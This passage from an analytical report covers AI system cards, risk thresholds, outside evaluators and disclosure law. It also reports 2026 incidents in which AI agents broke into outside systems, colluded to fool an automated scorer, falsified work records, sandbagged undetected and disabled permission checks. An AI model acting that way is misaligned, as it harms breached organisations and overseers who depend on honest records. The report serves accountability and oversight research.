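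| Usefulness as rated by chemistry experts | Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, one gave it 0 | Same scale |

All the data so far is self-reported. Anthropic used the first two rows to support its view that Mythos 5.1 may have reached CB-1, and it treats the model as if it had. This is a cautious judgement, because the main downside if it is wrong is that the safeguards block some harmless work.

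The most reassuring number in the table comes from the DNA test, which Anthropic plans to drop because a high score may not mean that the designs would work in a laboratory. The automatic scoring can reject valid approaches and pass designs that would never produce a working virus.

The conclusion that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 depends much more on judgement, and one exercise provided evidence against it. Frontier Design Group, an outside firm, paired five biologists with experts in using language models and gave the teams 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease, and the other three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier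 Design concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario, and Anthropic agreed.

This is evidence against a company's argument that its model can't replace scarce experts. But five teams is a very small sample, and a specialist in plant disease isn't necessarily one of the world's best experts. All the teams had the model, so we can't tell from the exercise how well they would have done without it, though seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible.

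Anthropic gave more weight to the model's weaknesses. Experts found that it rarely had new ideas, presented optimistic plans until someone challenged them, and made mistakes that only a knowledgeable user would catch, including quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more. No expert gave it a 4. These are good reasons, but Anthropic admits to "some uncertainty" and doesn't say what score or how many errors would have led it to the opposite conclusion. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of companies' safety practices, recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. A quantitative threshold would be easier to check, but it would help only if the test measured the danger well, which the DNA test shows is hard to do.

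The thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Readers comparing verdicts from before and after that month need to check that both are based on the same threshold.

Readers have to do some work even to establish which version of a model was tested. In its summary of findings on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that it ran all the evaluations on the final snapshot. A few pages later, it explains that the people probing the model generally used an earlier version without the training to refuse harmful requests, and that several automated scores also came from that version. This was sensible, because testers can't see what a model can do when it refuses to answer. But the two statements are hard to reconcile, and readers need the longer explanation to know which version the scores describe.

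Anthropic lists the safeguards for a CB-1 model. Automated classifiers block dangerous requests, vetted users can get exemptions, outsiders can earn rewards for finding flaws, and security controls protect the weights. The company believes these make the risk "low, but still not negligible" and refers readers to its Risk Report for the reasons. The public version of that report has redactions, so readers can't examine the whole argument.

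Both cards also describe the biological safeguards as the same ones Anthropic applied to an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic changed those safeguards in August. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company cut blocked biology requests by about 85% because the filters were stopping too much harmless work, while still barring fields such as virology and toxicology. The cards' executive summaries don't specify whether "the same safeguards" means the settings at Fable 5's launch or the looser ones.

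### Cyberattacks in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reached the opposite verdict on its own model, Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI based this on internal tests from the previous few days and on experts' assessments. By the release on 3 September, it had concluded that the model met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

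A reader has less reason to doubt this verdict than Anthropic's on CB-2, because it obliged OpenAI to take expensive precautions. OpenAI did have something to gain from it, since a "Critical" rating is also good publicity for a model's capabilities. But the reader's main question becomes whether the safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI's overview of Astra gives little data. Most of its claims compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in phrases such as "significantly more robust". One of the few figures comes from a simulation with more than 54,000 programming tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The overview doesn't give the number of flags for either model, so readers can't tell from it whether Astra's number is reassuringly low. The full system card has more detail.

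OpenAI also disclosed an unflattering result that weakens the first two steps in the chain. When instructed to, Astra can deliberately do badly on a test without OpenAI's monitors noticing. OpenAI notes that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security rules overall, but a low score on a risk test is still less reassuring if the model can fake it.

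### What a score leaves out

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index (Wan et al.) found that 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four published risk tests when they released the model. Only IBM described its risk tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. None reported the overlap between its training and test data.

Overlap between test questions and training data can change a score substantially. If 30 of a test's 100 questions were in the training data, a model that remembers those 30 and can solve half of the others scores 65, although it would score about 50 on new questions. The extra 15 points make the model look more capable than it is in an advertisement and more dangerous than it is in a risk test, so a developer that wants to release the model has some reason to look for overlap in its risk tests.

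A second omission, concerning elicitation, usually makes a model look safer. Elicitation is testers' term for drawing out a model's abilities, which includes giving it tools, more time, better instructions, extra training or repeated attempts. If a model completes a dangerous task 20% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success. A card that reports 20% is accurate, but an attacker who can recognise a success and keep trying has much better odds.

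Smaller choices can change which model scores higher on Anthropic's virology test. The company recently updated the test to work with newer models' settings for reasoning and effort. On the old version, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, which seems right, but a reader who saw only one pair of scores might have thought one model was slightly more dangerous.

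Developers have a commercial reason to get the best possible score on a programming test and a weaker reason to do so on a weapons test, where success may delay a release. They don't necessarily hold back. Anthropic, for example, used a version of its model without refusals to see what the model could do. Outsiders can judge the effort only if the developer describes it, including the number of attempts and how much time the model had.

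*STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests for chemical and biological risks. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and includes a three-page template for developers to fill in. Under the standard, a developer explains which threat a test represents, how it built and graded the test, how it elicited the model's abilities, how humans performed, and how the results affected its conclusion. The standard measures the quality of the report, not the safety of the model, so a developer could follow it fully and still release a dangerous model, though readers of the report would be better able to object.

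Anthropic already does some of this for Mythos 5.1. It prints the full scales its experts used and compares the model with human experts on the virology questions. But comparing a model with people raises its own elicitation problem. In a test of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic gave the model two hours of tool use and one million tokens, while the human participants had been told to spend at most two to three hours. The times are similar, but an attacker might spend far more on computing power than one million tokens would cost.

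### Grades for companies and documents for agents

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades the testing itself as well as what companies publish about it. For its Summer 2026 index, it gathered evidence on nine companies until 3 June, from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators and weighting them as they chose. The final grades are averages.

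One area, risk assessment, covers tests for dangerous abilities, how much effort went into eliciting those abilities, trials with human participants, independent review, outside testing before release, and rewards for reporting flaws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. Anthropic had the best overall grade, also a C+.

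The reviewers' comments are more useful than the letter grades because some of them identify what is missing between a company's test results and its decisions. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI has no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision, so its thresholds commit it to almost nothing. The institute also wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its internal safety advisory group. It couldn't establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release without the executives' agreement. A reader who accepts all of these companies' test results may still not know who would act on a bad one.

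The grades have weaknesses as evidence. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the seven reviewers disagreed. Companies also earn credit on two indicators for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a public statement on superintelligence that it organised. Both indicators are in the information-sharing area, so they don't affect the grades for risk assessment.

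A system card for a model may also give a customer little information about a product built on it. One such product is an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with tools, for instance by browsing websites or editing files. A model that is harmless in a chat window can do damage as an agent with permission to delete a company's records. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) records 45 pieces of information on each of 30 prominent agents. Only four had a system card of their own. For 25 of the 30, the developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there were no results from outside testers.

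OpenAI has since filled one such gap by adding to an existing card. According to the change log in Astra's system card, the company added an appendix on 29 September about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model (OpenAI, 2026). This keeps the information in one place, but a business that read the card at launch would have to check it again to learn about dots.

### Late, missing and thin cards

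In 2025, three large developers released important models without a card on the day.

| Model | Released | Card | What the company or its adviser said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | The release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | xAI had tested for dangerous abilities, according to its safety adviser |

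Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to paying subscribers at once and to free users within days, so a great many people were using it before they could read about its risks. Google's explanation, reported in *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (TechCrunch, 2025), would be persuasive if only a few testers had used the model.

OpenAI has the better argument, which TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) reports. A company that has already tested a more capable model may learn little from repeating every test on a weaker one. But OpenAI named GPT-4.1 as the replacement for GPT-4.5 on the day GPT-4.1 came out. Customers who switched moved from a model with a system card to one without, and OpenAI could easily have published a page explaining why the earlier tests still applied.

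Outsiders learned from the adviser's statement that xAI had test results for Grok 4, but they had to wait six weeks to see any.

The problems documented in 2026 involve thin cards more than missing ones. DeepSeek's card for V4 had no risk tests. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading Anthropic's cards for Mythos and Opus 4.7. Length isn't a reliable measure of disclosure, and the card for Mythos 5.1, at more than 200 pages, is hard to use for anyone who needs a quick answer. But it includes the outlying score of 0 from a chemist and the awkward result of the crop disease exercise, both of which a shorter card might have left out.

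Cards can also change after release. On 22 September, OpenAI noted in Astra's card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended, and added the model's results on the new versions. The dated note lets readers see that the evidence changed. Because of such updates, two people who quote "the GPT-6 Astra system card" may be quoting different results, so they should give the date of the version they used.

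### Models at work inside the company

A system card published on release day comes too late to be a warning about the model's earlier use inside the company. Developers use new models internally to write code, generate training data and test other models, sometimes long before customers get them. A model with access to the company's systems could leak its weights or tamper with the training of its successor.

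Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of things to publish about such models. They include any model that does privileged work, such as AI research or maintaining the company's infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. Their questions fall into four groups:

- **Capabilities:** how the model relates to public ones, how it scores on a few tests of AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing it uses.
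- **Usage:** which tasks it does, how long it works without human direction, and what proportion of its changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safeguards:** how the company monitors the model, and whether staff have tried to make it fool the monitors.
- **Governance:** who has access, which uses the company forbids, and what it will do if the model behaves badly.

This is a proposal, so it does not measure how much companies disclose now. Charnock and colleagues accept that some answers would reveal research plans to competitors or encourage them to race. They suggest that developers publish summaries, delay releasing the sensitive parts, and give details to regulators or outside experts bound by confidentiality agreements. To limit the work, a company could report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

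The summaries could easily become too general. Readers could not learn from "We use the model for coding" whether the model can change the code that trains its successor. The question about human review is better because a company can answer it with a percentage that reveals no trade secrets, and a fall from 90% to 20% would be informative without further explanation.

Companies already publish some information about unreleased models and internal use. Anthropic's August Risk Report has a section on unreleased models and another on how the company reviews a model before using it internally. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks and, very rarely, starting helper agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but readers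 can't work out the number of cases from the summary because it leaves out the total number of completions monitored. If Anthropic monitored 100 million, there could have been nearly 10,000 cases.

OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. The Future of Life Institute had recommended in July that OpenAI assess internal risks before broad internal use. The year's incidents may have influenced the new rule more than the recommendation did, but because OpenAI published the rule, outsiders can ask whether the company followed it for the next model.

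Outsiders occasionally get to test a developer's systems directly. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, who works at METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities that no one could have found by reading a system card.

### What an outside test adds

METR also tested Opus 5.5 before its release. According to its summary (METR, 2026), it worked under an unpaid agreement and had access to the model for 10 business days. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR evaluated whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not set out to verify that Anthropic had complied with any of its thresholds, and it did not assess whether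 the model behaves as intended.

Those limits matter because Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names METR and Frontier Design as outside evaluators, which a hurried reader could take as approval of the whole model. METR's work is evidence for Anthropic's claims about AI research, but not for its claim about biological weapons.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is the clearest example of what an outside tester can add. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how many hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It published three figures for Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ only in how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the work.

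The scoring can matter a lot. For example, suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in eight, cheats in six and fails in six.

| How the tester treats cheating | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Leaves those attempts out | 8 of 14 | 57% |
| As success | 14 of 20 | 70% |

The time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. In this example, the tasks are longer than the model's horizon if cheating counts as failure, but within it under the other two methods. When a model cheats often on long tasks, the choice of method can change the horizon a lot. For Sol, the lowest figure is a long working day and the highest is almost seven working weeks, at least 24 times as long.

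A business that wants to know how much work the model can do without cheating should count cheating as failure, but that may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks properly if it had found no shortcut. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it never did. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust, and it had already warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

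If OpenAI had published only the 11.3-hour figure in a system card, the card could have been accurate, but readers would not have known that the result depended on a scoring rule. An outside tester has less reason to choose a rule that suits the developer. But METR depends on developers for access to their models, which limits its independence.

### Do detailed results help attackers?

Developers have a good reason not to publish everything about risk tests. A transcript in which an expert and a model design a pathogen could help someone repeat the work. A list of prompts that got past a filter would help an attacker until the developer fixed the filter. Charnock and colleagues add that models themselves might use details of the monitoring system to evade it.

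The argument is much weaker for most of what system cards leave out. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one of ten pathogens. Readers learned how the model performed without seeing the pathogen's name or the DNA sequence, which would have been useful mainly to an attacker. Developers can also safely publish the number of experts and attempts, the time allowed, the test date, the snapshot tested and the percentage of train-test overlap. Knowing whether three chemists or thirty rated a model would help a government a lot in deciding how far to trust the rating, and would be almost no help to an attacker.

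Some results are useful to both the public and attackers. If a company reports that its filters fail in 5% of attempts, the public learns that the protection is imperfect, and attackers learn that repeated attempts may succeed. The company could give the details to an outside evaluator immediately and publish the rate after fixing the worst flaws. This works only if the evaluator is allowed to say publicly whether the unpublished evidence supports the company's conclusion. Otherwise, readers of a redacted report have to trust the company on the points where the risk is greatest.

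## The 2026 agent incidents: company reports, outside investigations and new legal duties

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their AI agents had accessed other organisations' computer systems without permission. Disclosure has to be fast in such cases because the owner of a breached system may not know anything needs fixing until someone tells them.

In the best-documented case, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test in July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past the blocks on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Meta disclosed an incident on 5 August, and Google confirmed one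 after a press report.

| Incident | Company knew | Those affected heard from the company | Public learned | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | Of the attack on 16 July, of OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI and Medicare, 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic, three organisations | – | – | 30 July | Anthropic |
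| Meta | – | – | 5 August | Meta |
| Google | – | – | After a press report | The press |

Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, mention the Anthropic, Google and Meta incidents without saying when the companies found out or whom they warned. Readers need to know when a company found out to judge whether its disclosure was prompt, because a company that announces a breach voluntarily may have known about it for months.

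In the first row, OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it realised it was responsible for the attack, and told the public a day later. But the attack had ended a week earlier, and Hugging Face had already found, stopped and announced it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Measuring disclosure time only from the day a company knew would favour companies that monitor their agents badly.

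The Medicare delay is harder to excuse. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI published a long report on Hugging Face while the government still didn't know about the Medicare breach. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, at least 29 days after recording the breach, by emailing an inbox where members of the public report security flaws.

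The Australian government caused some of the remaining delay. Staff noticed the email the following afternoon but did not confirm the flaw until 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the matter nine days after the email arrived. The government's systems had not detected the breach either.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* quotes his conclusion that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". By then, OpenAI had told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. One case isn't much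 evidence, but it suggests that the Medicare delay came from habit rather than technical difficulty.

Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government websites. This is reassuring if the search was reliable, but nobody outside the company appears to have repeated it.

### What readers could have known beforehand

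Anyone who followed METR's work had reason to expect an incident like the Hugging Face attack. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It also found that agents given hard tasks often broke rules and acted deceptively. In METR's June evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, cheated enough to make its time horizon almost impossible to state.

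These documents described a general tendency. They could not tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had already gone online without permission, which OpenAI had seen for itself. OpenAI lists the early signs in its technical report of 26 August:

- **26 May:** An internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it shouldn't have and exchange messages with other agents on an improvised message board.
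- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test but advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- **5 July:** After another alert, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system, and took the system offline.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.
- **8 July:** Agents in those tests reached the internet again.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. A public notice in June would probably have been too vague to protect Hugging Face, since the agents had not yet seriously attacked its systems. But an outsider who read that agents had taken over an internal system might have asked why the tests were about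 to start again. According to OpenAI, even the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time, so there was an information gap within the company too.

### OpenAI's account and METR's

OpenAI gave its first public account on 21 July, in a statement headed "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models were responsible and called the findings preliminary. It described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release", but said a week later that this was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the alert on 19 July, but the statement omitted the two earlier alerts that staff had investigated.

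OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit research group, to study what the agents had done. Both reports came out on 26 August.

| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Period | May to late July | Mostly 7–13 July |
| Main subject | How the agents got out, how OpenAI responded, what it will change | How the agents worked together, and why |
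| Control of the text | OpenAI | METR, subject to OpenAI's redactions |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave a different explanation of the attack from OpenAI's, which had written on 21 July that its models broke in to obtain the test's solutions. METR found that the agents could produce the required answers within hours of finding one another. But they worried that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the answers improperly, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how answers were obtained, so an agent could have passed by submitting its improper answer.

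The agents were trying to deceive whoever checked their work as well as get the answers, so a company could not solve the problem just by guarding the answers better. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had falsified the record of what it did. All the cases METR found were small experiments, and it could not rule out that it had missed subtler ones. Anyone who relies on test results, such as a developer writing a system card, needs to know whether the model has tampered with the records behind them.

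METR also found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. The test itself was part of the cause. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into by the permitted route, so agents assigned those programs could pass only by finding another way.

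OpenAI's report is the better source on what the company knew and did, because METR had agreed not to examine that, but it gives less evidence. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that it leaves out the exact prompt the agents received. It also includes no code and none of the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. Hugging Face had published a shorter but more technical account in July.

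#### What METR could see

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and received the contents of the main message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI first gave METR only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited the investigators back and supplied a broader one, and METR substantially expanded and revised its report. METR estimates that the agents in the final set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. The episode reflects well on OpenAI, which could have refused to supply more data. It also shows that an investigator who accepts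 the first set of files may describe only the part of an incident that the company searched for.

METR's access was limited. It could not search OpenAI's systems directly, or question the prototype that made up about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to that prototype. The agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the full extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix them. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or confirm its claims. Because OpenAI drew on METR's work for that report, agreement between the two is not always independent confirmation. Hugging Face's records are more useful as an independent check. They show that the agents' access ended on 13 July, and METR's transcripts support that date.

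There was also too much material for three people to read, so METR delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the terms. It limited the public report to 30 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR stands by its findings, but admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Brief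 independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if companies won't grant it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR arrived at OpenAI more than two weeks after the attack. Evaluators already working inside a company might notice trouble sooner. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise.

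Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its argument is still hard to dispute in this case, because OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved, so a test before release would not have covered it.

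Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started work and would publish its risk assessments. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

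The last of these terms improves on METR's agreement with OpenAI in the summer. Readers can't judge a redacted passage, but they can learn that the evaluator considered it important. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, has narrower access, however, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The public could therefore learn more about Anthropic's handling of rogue agents than about its evidence on weapons, where the case for secrecy is stronger.

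OpenAI took longer and promised less, signing agreements on 16 November with four assessors, including METR and Apollo, for what it called a first phase. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House accord, and didn't mention the pledge. OpenAI has so far kept only part of the pledge, but it is too early to call it broken because the first phase may lead to fuller access.

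It is also unclear how freely OpenAI's staff can talk to evaluators. The company dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but even an evaluator with full access to documents will miss things if employees are afraid to point them out. METR has asked companies to allow private interviews with staff.

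The White House accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, commits companies to internal controls and to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. Each company chooses its own auditor. As Anthropic describes the pledge, the companies promised to partner with auditors, which does not guarantee that outsiders will see the auditors' findings.

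### What the laws require, and who gets to read it

Rules in California, New York and the EU are directly relevant to such incidents. The California and New York laws place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU's code is for providers of models with systemic risk.

| | In force | What the public gets | What officials get | Penalty |
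|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework, report with each new frontier model | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, regular summaries of risks from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Safety framework, yearly report from a new state office | Incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
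| EU Code of Practice | August 2025 | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to reduce risk | Full reports, serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Fines under the AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 |

Illinois' SB 315 adds outside audits from 2028. Whether they narrow the information gap for the public will depend on how much of each audit is published.

Officials get the most useful information. Charnock and colleagues point out that SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state a summary every quarter, while the EU code asks them to describe how they use a model to develop and test others. Neither specifies which facts about internal models a company must make public. The prototype behind the Hugging Face attack was one such internal model. California requires a public report when a company makes a new model available to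 others, but OpenAI never planned to make this one available. Any warning about it in OpenAI's quarterly summary would have gone to the state's emergency services office, not to Hugging Face.

The deadlines would have helped in the Medicare case if the rules had covered it. OpenAI wrote to Australia on 10 September. If counted from 12 August, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August, the EU code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach on 17 August, and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August.

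But SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of the definition concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, so a breach of a portal that holds aggregated health statistics would probably not qualify. The Hugging Face incident has a stronger case for qualifying, because the definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The definition excludes tests designed to bring out such deception, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so whether the incident qualifies is open to argument.

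Even in a clear-cut case, a hospital whose system an agent had entered would not necessarily hear about it under California's law. Reports go to the state, which exempts them from public records requests and plans to publish anonymized totals from 2027.

SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, something the voluntary promises can't do. Grossman's argument that sellers will reveal their quality depends on such a ban on lying. The ban works only if someone can discover the lie, which again requires outsiders with access.

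### A higher standard or a legal minimum?

Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure of incidents because it would set "clear expectations". OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary actions, and it ended up sending an email to a public inbox. A rule that named the recipient and the deadline would have settled both questions for OpenAI. It would also have removed the advantage of staying quiet. When one developer admits a breach and a rival says nothing, readers can't tell whether the rival's agents behaved better or its staff looked less carefully.

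The EU's training-data summaries support this view, since most of the ones researchers found appeared only around the time fines became possible. But many were vague, which supports the opposite view, that companies required by law to publish a summary will disclose as little as the law allows. Once lawyers know what the law requires, they have reason to advise against disclosing more. A weaker commitment can replace a stronger one even without a law. Altman had promised OpenAI's evaluators employee-level access, but a few weeks later the company could measure itself against the weaker accord instead.

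Punishment can also discourage companies from being open about incidents. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that governments should first consider enforcing existing laws, such as those against breaking into computers. If they do, a company that reports its agent's break-in may give prosecutors evidence against it. METR's six days at OpenAI went far beyond what SB 53 requires, and a company expecting prosecution might not have given METR access to its transcripts.

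Plane crash investigations suggest a way around part of this problem. American law keeps the safety board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, so investigators can look for causes without deciding who pays. Legislators could protect AI investigations in the same way and still allow fines for companies that conceal an incident. Victims would lose some useful evidence, though they could still present their own.

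Judging by the 2026 incidents, the case for a legal duty is strongest for prompt notice. Telling the owner of a breached system reveals no trade secret, and the voluntary approach failed to produce prompt notice in the Medicare case. The case is weaker for deep investigations, because OpenAI gave METR more than any of these laws would have obtained for the public. Companies with a duty to notify could still invite investigators. Information Age expects Australia's government to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. That legislation could require developers to warn the owner of a breached system directly, even when nobody has been hurt.

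## Who uses the disclosures, and what changes as a result

Most disclosures have no obvious recipient who knows what to do next, unlike a notice telling a hospital that an AI agent has entered its network. They change something only if a reader finds them, understands them and acts. Shen and colleagues set out three conditions for closing what they call the impact gap. Readers have to understand the disclosure, they need an alternative to switch to, and their choices have to push companies towards the improvement that lawmakers wanted. Disclosures about training data may fail the second condition as well as the first, because a customer who objects to the data has no alternative if every good model learned from much the same copy of the internet.

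The third condition draws on research into older disclosure laws. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined 18 policies, 15 of them American. It found that the successful ones gave people facts they wanted when and where they were making a decision, and that companies noticed the change in people's choices and responded. It rated eight of the American policies using other researchers' studies.

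| Policy | Rating | Who used the information |
|---|---|---|
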